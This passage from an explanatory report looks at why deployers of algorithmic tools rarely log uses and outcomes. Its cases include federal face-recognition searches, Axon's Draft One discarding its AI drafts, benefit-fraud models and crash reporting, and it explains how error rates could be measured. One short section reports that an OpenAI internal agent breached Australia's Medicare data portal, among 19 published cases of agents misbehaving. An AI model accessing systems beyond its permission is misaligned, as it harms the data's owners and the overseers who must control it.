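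Publicity can also raise a false alarm, as it apparently did with Apple Card, where the regulator found no unlawful discrimination. Lawsuits are especially easy to misread because a complaint contains one side's allegations, and news reports may repeat them long before a judge weighs them. In September 2026, nearly three years after the families sued UnitedHealth, social-media posts were presenting the 90 per cent figure as breaking news. Potter wrote his account partly to explain where the figure came from.

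### Does publicity distort priorities?

A regulator that sets its priorities by news coverage may spend its time on a few terrible arrests and neglect a hiring tool that rejects thousands of suitable people unnoticed. Companies have a similar incentive to fix whatever embarrassed them most recently. This is a serious objection because, given the selection described above, the number of known cases depends as much on how visible a harm is as on how common it is.

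Defenders of lawsuits and journalism can reply that the other channels were not working. Michigan's benefits agency did not follow its own lawyer's advice, and Australia's Ombudsman accepted the calculation that produced the false debts. The EEOC dismissed Mobley's complaint before later supporting him in court. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) states that the agency had never sued over an employer's use of AI, though that apparently excludes its case over software that automatically screened out older applicants. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the White House's 2025 order against disparate impact also covered the EEOC. Mobley's private lawsuit could still continue.

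Because lawsuits and journalism bring harms to light, people's ability to sue and reporters' access to records are worth protecting. But the number of publicly known victims is a poor basis for ranking tools, since a tool with no known victims might be harmless or might be used on people without their knowledge.

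## Why do deployers rarely log uses and outcomes?

A deployer could look for its own mistakes and work out how often it made them, without waiting for a victim to sue, if it kept both a use log and outcome records. A use log records each use of a tool and what staff did next, while outcome records cover later events such as dropped charges or successful appeals. Few deployers seem to keep both, and some can't list the tools their staff use.

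### Searches that federal agencies could not count

For its report *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, questioned 14 agencies that used face-recognition systems from outside sources, such as state police forces and private companies, in criminal investigations. Only Immigration and Customs Enforcement had a way to track which of these systems its employees used, and it was still setting that up. One agency had to poll its field offices, where staff answered from memory. Another said its employees used no outside systems, then asked them and learned that they had run more than 1,000 searches on one.

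GAO found that 13 of the 14 agencies did not know which systems their staff used. It did not ask whether they logged each search, which is a stricter requirement.

For a second report, *Facial Recognition Services* (2023), GAO tried to count the searches that seven agencies had run on commercial and non-profit services. Six agencies reported about 63,000 searches between October 2019 and March 2022, about 60,000 of them run before the agencies required any training in face recognition. GAO explains that the true total is higher, because neither the FBI nor its vendor Marinus Analytics had counted the FBI's searches on Marinus's service. Another provider, Thorn, kept only the date of the latest search for each photograph, so five searches of one photograph would count as one. The seventh agency, Customs and Border Protection, had no figures, although its officials believed that staff rarely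 used the face-recognition features.

At three other agencies, including the Secret Service, headquarters had not known that staff were using these services, because they had signed up for free trials. Local police often keep poor records too, and Miami's detailed records were unusual among the departments the Washington Post contacted.

By March 2026, 11 of the 13 agencies had introduced some way of tracking outside systems, according to GAO. What they record varies.

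| Agency | What it records, as GAO describes it |
|---|---|
| Homeland Security Investigations (part of ICE) | Service, date, case number, number of photographs submitted, result |
| Postal Inspection Service | System, date, employee, case number |
| Secret Service | System, owner, date |
| Food and Drug Administration investigators | System, owner, how it helped their work |
| FBI | Which systems it buys |

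Only the first of these descriptions includes the search result, and none covers whether the match was correct. The Drug Enforcement Administration and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) are the two agencies without a tracking method. Both told GAO they had stopped drafting their own rules, or never started, because the Justice Department had put its final policy on hold. These two agencies and the State Department's security bureau had not yet assessed the risks of the outside systems, including the systems' accuracy.

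GAO had also recommended that Customs and Border Protection find out how often its staff used face recognition. The agency instead let both services expire and told staff to stop using them, so probably nobody will ever know how many searches it ran.

### New York's lists of AI tools

New York City's government has a similar problem with AI tools in general. In August 2026, State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published a follow-up to his 2023 audit of how the city governs its use of AI. City officials had only partly carried out his three earlier recommendations. The news outlet City & State reported that the city still had no complete list of its AI tools, relied on agencies to report their own, and left some risk assessments voluntary. Smart Cities Dive reported that the city had also not finished setting up monitoring of the tools' accuracy and bias.

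A city spokesperson replied that the city's latest annual list, published in March, contained a record number of tools. Agencies may be reporting more fully or using more AI, and nobody can tell which without a complete list. The city was also due to open an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June, with powers to assess agencies' tools and a process for public complaints. By August, the city had budgeted for six posts but had announced nothing about the office's work.

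The same doubt applies to the state government's first list. *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026) found that only 13 of roughly 100 state agencies reported using AI in a way that could directly affect the public. Some of the others may have had nothing to report, but the low number added to concerns that the state's guidelines were too ambiguous.

### No duty, and nobody in charge

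Many deployers keep no log because nobody requires one. When one is required, they often start it quickly. The Postal Inspection Service told its inspectors to start recording their searches in October 2021, four months after GAO's report. But a requirement may not be enough if nobody enforces it. The Justice Department's interim policy has required ATF and the Drug Enforcement Administration to track their use of face recognition since December 2023.

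Organisations may agree that somebody should keep records, but each may think the job belongs to another. The tax service's criminal investigators told GAO that they did not track outside systems because they did not own them. Postal inspectors said that a system's owner was responsible for governing its use. Marinus Analytics, which owns one such system, told GAO that it could start counting searches if a client asked.

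The work of keeping records is a weaker explanation, at least for face recognition. When GAO asked the 13 agencies about tracking the systems their staff used, seven said it was feasible or raised no particular concern, and the other six did not comment. Logging every search takes more work, but often not much. Miami police ran 2,500 searches in four years, or about 12 a week. If each entry took five minutes, the log would take an hour a week. Finding out what happened to the 186 people arrested would take longer per case, but there was less than one such arrest a week.

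A benefits agency or large employer makes far too many decisions to log by hand, but its software can log them. Michigan's MiDAS did some of this by marking its automatic steps "batch". Finding and combining records that nobody designed for tracking uses and outcomes may take more work than logging, especially when several organisations hold them.

### Leads left out of the file

Many police policies treat a face match as only a lead, and some officers seem to conclude that it doesn't belong in the case file. The Coral Springs police, for example, told detectives not to document their leads.

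But an agency can treat a match as only a lead and still record it. According to GAO, Homeland Security Investigations also uses these services only for leads or to identify possible victims, and it requires staff to record every result in both the case file and a separate tracking sheet. A weak lead is arguably more important to record than a strong one, because someone may later need to check whether the police relied on it too heavily.

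### Outcomes that other institutions learn first

Even a careful log of searches will miss most errors if nobody updates it. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Christopher Gatlin more than two years after the facial recognition search, so in a log that stopped at his arrest, the search would have been recorded as a success.

The outcome usually reaches a different institution from the one that used the tool. In Miami, the police ran face searches but did not necessarily hear how each case ended, while prosecutors knew which charges they had dropped but usually not that police had run a search. In Michigan, each of the judges' early rulings against MiDAS went into the file of the claimant it concerned. Nobody in either place had the job of combining this information.

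Employers and lenders have the harder problem of selective labels, because no amount of record-keeping can recover an outcome that never happened.

### Draft One's disappearing drafts

Draft One is an AI program that writes police reports, made by Axon, the American company that makes Taser stun guns and many police body cameras. The software transcribes audio from an officer's camera, and a version of ChatGPT turns the transcript into a draft with bracketed gaps where information is missing. The officer corrects the draft, types their name under a statement that they have reviewed it, and usually copies the text into the department's records system.

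Suppose an officer asks a man whether he took a bicycle, and the man says "yeah" to show that he is listening. Software drafts a report from the recording, and the finished version says he admitted the theft. The recording may show that the report is wrong, but a defence lawyer would need the original draft to tell whether the software or the officer introduced the error. A police chief would need many drafts to find out how often the software makes such mistakes and how often officers catch them.

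In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, published an investigation based on Axon's manuals and on records requested from police departments. It found that Draft One did not keep its drafts, which disappeared when an officer copied the text elsewhere and closed the browser window. The software's logs recorded that an officer had asked for a draft and signed the statement, but not what the officer had changed.

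Departments also could not easily list the reports that officers had written with Draft One. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to search for them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required officers to include a sentence mentioning Draft One, so it could search for those words and get a total to use as a denominator. It found more than 3,000 reports from about four months.

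Axon had some of the information its customers lacked. When a reporter asked police in Frederick, Colorado, for their AI-written reports, an Axon employee said the department would have to look through individual officers' logs, because this "wasn't a scenario we anticipated needing to make easy". Axon then exported the list from its internal records. A police administrator told the company, "We love having new toys until the public gets wind of them."

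Axon has given several reasons for not keeping drafts. A product manager said at a public discussion that it was "by design", because the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. In Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, a company spokesperson said that Draft One follows the usual practice for police reports, in which departments save only the final, approved version. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) adds that the company wants to avoid storing reports outside a department's own records system.

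The comparison with ordinary reports is weaker than it seems. The officer is the only author of an ordinary report, so earlier versions reveal little about who made a mistake. With Draft One, the software writes the first version and the officer is supposed to check it, so nobody can tell whether the check worked unless that version is saved.

Axon can also readily compare drafts with final reports. Axon's *FAQ* (2025) describes a programme in which a language model compares the two and summarises the officers' edits, so that the company can make its drafts more accurate. Axon could keep those summaries for up to seven years. Draft One can require an officer to change at least 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the words before submitting a report, so it must be able to measure the changes.

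Axon has since made the software easier to check. In the third quarter of 2025, Axon (2025) announced reports that let departments see how many drafts each officer had generated. It then scheduled a December release for a setting that keeps the original drafts. Axon attributes the setting to new legislation in its guide. A new California law requires police to keep the first draft, and EFF had pointed out that this would force either Axon to change the product or its customers to save the drafts themselves.

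The new setting is off by default, which Axon says gives departments time to update their rules on how long to keep records. When turned on, it saves only the first, unedited draft, not the notes an officer can type or dictate before the software starts writing. The log records whether the officer supplied notes, but not their contents. If a saved draft contains a false detail, an auditor may still be unable to tell whether the software invented it or took it from the officer.

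### What privacy rules prevent

Some information, such as the race of credit-card applicants, is missing because rules forbid organisations to collect or keep it. ICE planned to stop outside companies from keeping the photographs that its agents submit. The plan is sensible because the photographs may show victims or innocent people, but it would also prevent the companies from rerunning old searches to test new software.

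Deletion can also destroy evidence of how an error happened. When a court orders police to erase a report from Axon's own records system, the software deletes the original AI draft too.

But a log doesn't need to contain photographs. Homeland Security Investigations is part of ICE, so the limit on outside companies covers its searches too, but its staff still record the date, case number and result of each search. Privacy rules can explain why a vendor no longer has a suspect's photograph, but not why an agency doesn't know how many searches it ran.

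### Deliberate avoidance or neglect?

Deployers have good reason to fear their own records, because a court can order them to hand those records over. After the Workday ruling, a law firm was advising companies on how to keep bias tests privileged, and some deployers have probably decided that keeping no log is even safer.

The gaps that GAO found in 2021 and 2023 look more like neglect than concealment. Headquarters staff who did not know about the free trials could hardly have decided to hide the searches. Several agencies also started keeping records within months of GAO's criticism, which suggests that they had no strong objection to doing so.

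Draft One's missing drafts and the Coral Springs instruction were both deliberate, but a deliberate choice is not necessarily an attempt to hide mistakes. Keeping sensitive reports off extra servers is a legitimate aim. Avoiding "disclosure headaches" is harder to defend, since the people who would ask for the drafts include defendants trying to show that a report is wrong.

The best evidence of why a department didn't log uses and outcomes would be records from when it made that decision. Emails, contract negotiations and legal advice might show that the department asked for logging and found it too expensive, or that its lawyers warned against creating evidence. Lawyers can often keep their advice confidential, though, so the most revealing records may be harder to get than the rest.

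How deployers act once logging becomes easy may also reveal why they rarely logged before. Draft One now has a setting that lets police departments keep drafts easily, and Axon's software records when an administrator changes it. A department that has never changed the setting may not have noticed it, but one that turned it on and then turned it off after a defence lawyer's request would have more to explain. Reporters could request the records of these changes without asking for any police reports.

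Fear and neglect can also reinforce each other. An official who notices that nobody is keeping a log may be reluctant to start one because it could later be used in court. If neglect is the main cause, making one person responsible or having the software keep records by default may be enough. Organisations that are avoiding scrutiny would probably need to face penalties for missing records, or have an outside body hold a copy.

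### What OpenAI found and when it told others

OpenAI uses a system to monitor its internal AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Fortune reported that by mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. A company that monitors its own tools can find such cases without waiting for a victim to complain.

A company that discovers a harm still has to decide whether to tell anyone. In June one of OpenAI's agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age. OpenAI may have known in June and waited about three months to tell the government, or its monitoring may have missed a serious incident for most of that time. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but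 the incident "completely unacceptable".

The 19 published cases don't show how often the agents misbehave. Only OpenAI can say how many tasks the agents carried out and how many other cases it found.

### Incidents missing from company filings

Publicly traded American companies have less freedom to stay silent about risks. Their SEC filings must disclose any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be liable for misleading statements. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tested how well these filings cover harms from AI. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and found 1,901 in which a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident. Language models sorted the incidents and filings into 24 types of risk, and the main model agreed closely with a human coder on samples of each.

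For half of the 1,901 incidents, the company did not mention that type of risk either before the incident or in its next report. This figure understates how often companies failed to disclose risks, because a general warning that AI may produce false information counted as disclosing that risk. Companies reported only 33 of the incidents, or 1.7 per cent.

The filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67 per cent of system failures, such as software errors and security flaws, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues think this is because companies report harms that could cost them money. A crash can lead to a lawsuit or a recall, but an individual cannot easily sue over damage to public debate.

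The study can't show what companies record privately. A company could log every mistake and lawfully leave them all out of its filings if each was too small to matter to investors. The study also relies on incident databases, which are biased towards errors that reached the news.

Vendors had already mentioned the relevant type of risk in 58 per cent of incidents involving AI systems they supplied, but deployers had done so in only 24 per cent of incidents involving systems supplied by someone else. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about faulty products, which can miss risks specific to AI. A vendor can also change a system without telling the companies that use it. Police forces and benefits agencies have no shareholders and do not file these reports.

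## What would records have to contain for errors to be measured?

Even Miami's detailed log of face searches could not show how many of the resulting arrests were mistakes. To calculate an error rate, a deployer needs to know how many times the tool was used and which uses went wrong.

### What to record each time

Suppose the police force that arrested Daniel Price, the invented warehouse worker, wanted to find out what had gone wrong and how often it happened. For each search, it would need these records:

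| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Case number | Which arrest, charge or appeal followed this search? |
| Date and time | Did police have other evidence before they ran the search? |
| User | Do some analysts' searches go wrong more often? |
| Tool version and settings | Which software, threshold and database produced the result? |
| Input and its quality | Was the probe image sharp enough to use? |
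| Full output with scores | Who else did the software suggest, and how close were their scores? |
| Human decision | Whom did the analyst pick, or did she reject everyone? |
| Other evidence | What else connected this person to the crime before the arrest? |
| Later outcome | Did prosecutors drop the charge, and why? |
| Group membership, held separately | Do errors happen more often to some groups? |

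Several of these fields help to distinguish software faults from staff mistakes. If Price scored 0.81 and the next man 0.80, the analyst had little reason to prefer Price, but a log that kept only his name would not show this. The version matters because a vendor may update the software mid-year, and a full-year average could conceal a sharp rise in errors after the update.

The force also has to log searches that didn't lead to an arrest. Otherwise it can't calculate what share of searches did, and it will lose evidence of false negatives. If detectives later catch the shop thief by other means and find that his photograph was in the database when they searched, they can tell from the log that the software missed him.

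Group membership should be in a separate file because a detective judging a match has no need to see a suspect's recorded ethnicity. A small team can join the two files by case number and give the police force only totals. For the bias audit of the Dutch student-grant agency DUO, the national statistics office supplied only totals, covering five separate years, according to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), so DUO did not have to learn any one student's origins.

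Without such a file, a deployer may be unable to test for bias at all. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had this problem with its fraud model for Universal Credit advances. In its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP tested only age out of the nine characteristics protected by British equality law. It had asked claimants optional questions about other characteristics, but fewer than 70 per cent of those the model flagged had given usable answers. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that Amnesty International told a parliamentary committee that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

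### Four hundred arrests

The case number is the most important field, because it joins the use log to the outcome record. A police force with only a use log might know that it ran 10,000 face searches last year, and a prosecutor with only outcome records might know that 60 cases collapsed because of mistaken identity, but neither would know which of those cases began with a face search or how many searches led to the wrong person.

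Suppose the two offices join their files. The 10,000 searches led to 400 arrests, and prosecutors later dropped 12 of those cases because police had the wrong person:

12 ÷ 400 = 3 per cent

With so few errors, chance noticeably affects the measured rate. The 95 per cent confidence interval, a standard range for this uncertainty, runs from about 1.7 to 5.2 per cent.

That range doesn't allow for errors that nobody noticed. Some of the other 388 people may also be innocent, so the force picks 100 of their cases at random and asks outside lawyers to reread the files, check the alibis and compare the photographs again. They find 2 more wrongful arrests. If the same rate holds for all 388, about 8 of those arrests were wrongful, which brings the total to about 20 and the error rate to 5 per cent.

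This estimate is still rough because it depends on just two discoveries. The 388 cases could plausibly contain from 2 to about 25 wrongful arrests, so the true rate for the year could be from 3.5 to about 9 per cent. Rechecking more files would narrow the range.

The lawyers must choose the files at random. If they reread only the cases of people who had complained, they would probably find more errors per file, but they could not assume the remaining files had the same error rate. Michigan did not need a sample because it reopened most of its old fraud findings, but few deployers will recheck tens of thousands of cases.

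### A hundred thousand benefit claims

A benefits agency can calculate how often its software is right when it flags a claim as fraudulent, without any extra checks. If the software flags 5,000 of 100,000 claims and investigators confirm fraud in 1,000 of the flagged claims, 20 per cent of the flags are right. But the agency doesn't know how many of the 95,000 unflagged claims were fraudulent.

To find out, it investigates a random sample of 1,000 of those claims and finds fraud in 10, or 1 per cent. At that rate, all 95,000 would include about 950 missed frauds.

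| | Fraud | No fraud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| **Not flagged (estimated)** | 950 | 94,050 | 95,000 |
| **Total** | 1,950 | 98,050 | 100,000 |

The software therefore catches 1,000 of about 1,950 frauds, or 51 per cent. Since the random check found only 10 frauds, the true figure could be between about 36 and 66 per cent.

The agency can then look up the 4,000 wrongly flagged people in the separate file on group membership. Suppose 20,000 of the claimants were born abroad and 80,000 were not.

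| | Born abroad | Born in the country |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Flagged | 2,125 | 2,875 |
| Confirmed fraud | 425 | 575 |
| Wrongly flagged | 1,700 | 2,300 |
| Share of flags that are right | 20% | 20% |
| Share of claimants wrongly flagged | 8.5% | 2.9% |

Claimants born abroad are about three times as likely to be wrongly flagged, but an official who looked only at the share of flags that are right would miss this, because that share is the same across the groups. Strictly, the agency should divide wrong flags by the number of honest claimants in each group rather than all claimants, but fraud is so rare here that this would barely change the result.

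DWP's figures show a similar pattern. Its model was 2.27 times as likely to flag a request from a non-UK national as one from a UK national, but staff refused about the same share of flagged requests from each group. Non-UK nationals were therefore also about 2.3 times as likely to be flagged and then cleared. The median wait for flagged people whom staff then approved was only one day longer. DWP said it would retrain the model, though it judged concerns of discrimination to be "minimal".

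DWP also has staff check a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk, mixed with high-risk ones. The staff don't see the risk score or know whether the model referred the request, so the model can't directly influence their judgement. DWP found that fraud was 2.9 times as common among the requests the model flagged as in the random sample.

The fairness assessment doesn't give the two percentages behind that ratio. They could be 29 and 10 per cent, or 2.9 and 1 per cent. If only 2.9 per cent of flags were right, about 97 of every 100 would be wrong. The assessment also doesn't estimate how much fraud the model misses, although DWP says it checks low-risk requests partly to monitor this. A separate transparency record, also called *Universal Credit Advances Model*, omits how often DWP uses the model and which version it runs, under an exemption that Trendall says is meant to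 protect the prevention and detection of crime.

In Sweden, journalists measured wrong flags using an inspectorate's dataset that the benefits agency had refused to release, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine*. The dataset covered more than 6,000 people whom the agency's model had flagged in 2017 (Lighthouse Reports, 2024). Sweden's data protection authority took up the case in June 2025, and the benefits agency has since suspended the model, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*.

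### Outcomes that never happened

A benefits agency can investigate an unflagged claim to find out whether it was fraudulent, but a lender that refused a loan cannot find out whether the applicant would have repaid it. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this problem its name, using bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant would come back for trial only if the judge releases him beforehand.

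In American bail cases, whether a defendant's outcome is recorded also depends on money. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that a judge may set an amount the defendant has to pay before going free. A defendant who can't pay stays in jail, so his outcome is missing too.

A lender's records might show that 95 per cent of its borrowers repay, but they would not show how many of the applicants it refused would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), which studies models that change the behaviour of the people they assess, calls it naive to ignore such missing cases and judge a model by the people it accepted.

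A lender can estimate how many of its refusals were mistakes by approving a few refused applicants at random. Suppose it refuses 10,000 applicants, then picks 200 of them by lottery and lends each $1,000. If 140 repay, about 70 per cent of the refusals were probably unnecessary, and the lender has lost at most $60,000. But a court can't use a lottery to release defendants it considers dangerous, and police can't arrest people at random to see whether they are guilty.

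Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers can sometimes replace a lottery. If a court assigns defendants to two judges at random, each judge gets a similar mix of cases.

| Out of 100 defendants | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 90 | 70 |
| Released and failed to return | 18 | 12 |

The lenient judge released 20 more people, and 6 more failed to return. If the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, then 14 of those 20 came back. If the only reason to jail them was the risk that they would not return, the strict judge was therefore wrong about 70 per cent of the people on whom the two judges differ. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2025) list many other decisions on which experts vary in leniency, including patents, loans and foster care placements.

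Lakkaraju and colleagues used such differences to test algorithms, in a method they call contraction. In the same example, the algorithm ranks the 90 people the lenient judge released and removes the 20 it rates riskiest. That leaves 70, the number the strict judge released. If 8 of those 70 failed to return, compared with 12 of the strict judge's 70, the algorithm did better at the same level of strictness. The test works because the court knows what happened to all 90. It can't show how the algorithm would do with the 10 defendants whom even the lenient judge kept in jail.

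A benefits office or a bank could compare decisions between staff members using a log of the case number, the user and the decision, provided that managers assigned cases at random. If the strictest loan officer always gets the riskiest applicants, differences between officers' decisions will mostly reflect differences between their applicants.

When neither a lottery nor a fair comparison is available, an analyst can still calculate a best and a worst case. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls facing this problem as a consultant to a company that made very small loans. When the software recommended refusing a loan that an officer had approved, the repayment record showed which decision was right. But there was no repayment record for loans that the software recommended approving and an officer had refused.

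Suppose the software would approve 700 applicants. Officers also approved 620 of them, of whom 31 defaulted, but refused the other 80. If all 80 would have repaid, the software's default rate is 31 in 700, or 4.4 per cent. If all 80 would have defaulted, it is 111 in 700, or 15.9 per cent. The range is due entirely to those 80 people, so it shrinks as the software and the officers agree more often about whom to approve. Ben-Michael and colleagues, whose work D'Amour was commenting on, showed that a randomised trial can narrow the range further. In their trial, some decisions are made with AI advice and others without it, and each set provides outcomes that may be missing from the other.

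The field for other evidence also matters because decision-makers may rely on information that isn't recorded elsewhere. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact answers only under assumptions that fail if a judge acts on important information missing from the record. If a loan officer refuses people who seemed evasive in an interview but doesn't record that reason, an analyst may wrongly assume they were just like approved applicants with the same income.

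Some researchers have filled in missing outcomes by assumption. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes earlier work that treated a case as a bad risk if several decision-makers consistently rejected similar ones. That may be reasonable when experts are usually right, but if they share a prejudice, the method will label the cases they reject because of it as bad risks.

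### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Even a complete outcome record can contain mistakes. It would probably list Francisco Arteaga's case as a correct match because he pleaded guilty, though he still says he is innocent. It could also list a correct match as an error, since prosecutors may drop a case against a guilty person when a witness moves away. The record should therefore give the reason for a dropped charge and distinguish a guilty plea from a conviction at trial.

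Benefit debts are even easier to misclassify, and Australia did so by counting unchallenged debts as correct. A better record would distinguish between debts an official verified, debts the person accepted and debts nobody challenged. The agency could then recheck a random sample of the unchallenged ones.

DWP counts a flag as correct if staff refuse the payment. Trendall reports that staff refused about 7,000 flagged requests over three years, saving less than £5 million. Some of the people refused may have been honest claimants who couldn't produce a document in time. Anyone refused could appeal or apply again, so DWP could check how many succeeded.

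Investigators' mistakes matter most when fraud is rare. In the example of 100,000 claims, investigators found 10 frauds in a random sample of 1,000 unflagged claims. If they wrongly see fraud in just 0.5 per cent of honest claims, about 5 of those 10 people did nothing wrong. Correcting those errors would cut the estimate of missed fraud from 950 to about 475 and raise the estimated share of fraud the software catches from 51 to 68 per cent. A second investigator should therefore recheck every fraud found in the sample, which takes little work when there are only 10.

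Investigators can also miss fraud. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) treats cases without a fraud finding as unknown, because nobody audited them or the audit may have missed fraud. Its method estimates the share of fraud that went unrecorded, but assumes this share is the same for everyone. That would be a poor assumption for an agency that investigates immigrants more often, because a larger share of other people's fraud would go unrecorded.

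Sometimes records contain a substitute for the outcome the deployer cares about. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) calls this a proxy and gives the example of re-arrest, which courts often use to judge predictions of reoffending. This measure counts a person who commits another crime without getting caught as a success, and an innocent person arrested because of a false face match as a reoffender.

### Pooling reports from the people affected

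If a deployer won't keep or share these records, the people affected can pool their own experiences. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test for this. People who believe a system has harmed them send in reports with a few details, such as their age, sex and race. The test checks whether any group sends in more than its share of the reports.

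To know what a group's share should be, the test needs a reference population, meaning everyone who could have been harmed. For a bank's lending model, that is everyone who applied for a loan. The test flags a group when there is strong evidence that

group's share of reports > β × group's share of the reference population

where β is a number the analyst chooses. A higher β demands a larger imbalance.

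A group may be overrepresented in reports because its members complain more readily. If β is 1.75 and the group files at most 1.25 times as many reports per harm as the average person, its true risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. The analyst can't calculate the 1.25 from the reports, so has to assume it or estimate it from other evidence.

Reports arrive over months, and an analyst who checks for a pattern after each one will eventually see one by chance. One version of the test avoids this by treating the evidence as a series of bets. Suppose people over 65 make up 10 per cent of a bank's applicants, and β is 1.5, so the question is whether they send more than 15 per cent of the reports. A gambler starts with £1. Each report from someone over 65 multiplies the gambler's money by 1.85, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.85. If exactly 15 per cent of reports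 come from people over 65, the game is fair, because

0.15 × 1.85 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 1

In a fair game, the chance of ever turning £1 into £290 is at most 1 in 290, however long the gambler plays. An analyst who tests 29 groups, and flags a group only when its £1 reaches £290, therefore has at most a 29 in 290, or 10 per cent, chance of ever flagging any group wrongly. If people over 65 actually send 40 per cent of the reports, the money will typically reach £290 after about 38 reports. The real test adjusts the size of the bets as it goes, which usually makes it faster.

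Dai and colleagues tried the test on real reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after Covid-19 vaccination. The reports came from VAERS, the American system for reporting possible vaccine side effects, and the reference population was everyone vaccinated. With β set at 2, the betting version would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, before published studies confirmed that young men were at most risk. But Dai and colleagues already knew to look for myocarditis, and they had to use separate figures for age and sex to estimate how many young men had been vaccinated.

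The lending experiment had no real complaints to draw on, so it used 2019 mortgage applications to three large American lenders and simulated reports from refused applicants, under different assumptions about who would complain. A refusal counted as harmful if the applicant had low debts relative to income. With β at 1.2, the betting version flagged its first group after an average of about 400 to 640 reports. The groups it flagged first suffered harmful refusals about 1.7 times as often as average. Raising β to 1.8 could increase the number of reports needed to more than 16,000.

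A faster version of the test was less reliable. When β was 1.6 and applicants in the worst financial health were the most likely to complain, the first groups it flagged had on average only 1.05 times the normal risk. Like The Markup's analysis, the mortgage results rely on public data that leaves out credit scores, so some of the refusals that the test counted as harmful may have been justified.

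Pooling reports doesn't require the deployer's log, but finding the reference population to compare them with might. Mortgage lenders have to publish the data needed for this comparison. Police don't publish the race of everyone whose photograph came up in a face search, and a city's population is a poor substitute. Suppose Black residents are 20 per cent of a city's population, but half of the people police arrest after face searches and half of those who report a wrongful arrest. They are then over-represented among the reports by a factor of 2.5 relative to the city's population, but not relative to the people arrested. The comparison with the city may show that police use the tool more against Black residents, but only the comparison with arrests can show whether its matches are wrong more often for the Black residents they arrest. Reports will also be missing from people who don't know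 about a search.

The test also can't produce an error rate without further assumptions about how often people report real and imagined harms. If a tool harms every group at the same rate, the test will flag none of them, even if that rate is 50%.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader scheme. People would report on a single system, and whoever runs the scheme would look for patterns in the reports and act on them. The vendor, the deployer or an outsider such as a charity could run it. A vendor could fix a problem quickly but might hide it. An outsider could publicise the problem but might know little about the system and run out of money.

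The scheme's success probably depends on whether anyone examines the reports together. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the American lending regulator, forwards each complaint to the company, which must respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that came from analysing those complaints together, although academics have found worrying trends in them. But VAERS staff watch for side effects that people report unusually often, and have discovered several that way. FairFare, a project that collects pay data from ride-hailing drivers, showed how much the companies were paying them and influenced legislation.

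In June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI systems. They warn that people may file false reports to manipulate the result, or may never learn that they can report. A charity trying this could start with a benefits agency, because claimants usually receive a letter when the agency accuses them, and official statistics may already describe the reference population.

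## Where records are compulsory, what have they shown?

A deployer can usually prevent anyone from calculating its error rate by keeping no records. In a few fields, regulators, courts or published policies require it to keep some. These records have revealed crashes, false alerts and injuries that the public would otherwise not have heard about. They seldom give an error rate, though, because most leave out either how often the tool was used or what later proved true.

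### Crashes without miles

In June 2021 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. The order covers automated driving systems, which drive the car themselves, and "Level 2" systems, which steer and brake while a human driver supervises. According to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving*, companies had to report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. Without the 30-second window, a company could leave out a crash in which the software switched itself off just before the impact.

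NHTSA's first summary, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes involving Level 2 systems, 273 of them in Teslas. Tesla had far more cars with these systems on the road than most rivals. Its cars also sent crash data to the company automatically, while some other makers heard about a crash only if a customer complained. A company could therefore look more dangerous than its rivals because it collected more complete crash data.

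The order doesn't require companies to report how many miles their vehicles drive with the technology on, so crash rates can't be calculated from the reports alone. Suppose one company reports 60 crashes in 50 million miles and another reports 12 crashes in 2 million. The first has 1.2 crashes per million miles and the second has 6, but someone who saw only the crash reports would think the first was worse. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has published its mileage voluntarily, and researchers have used it to calculate crash rates. A company with a bad rate would have less reason to publish its mileage.

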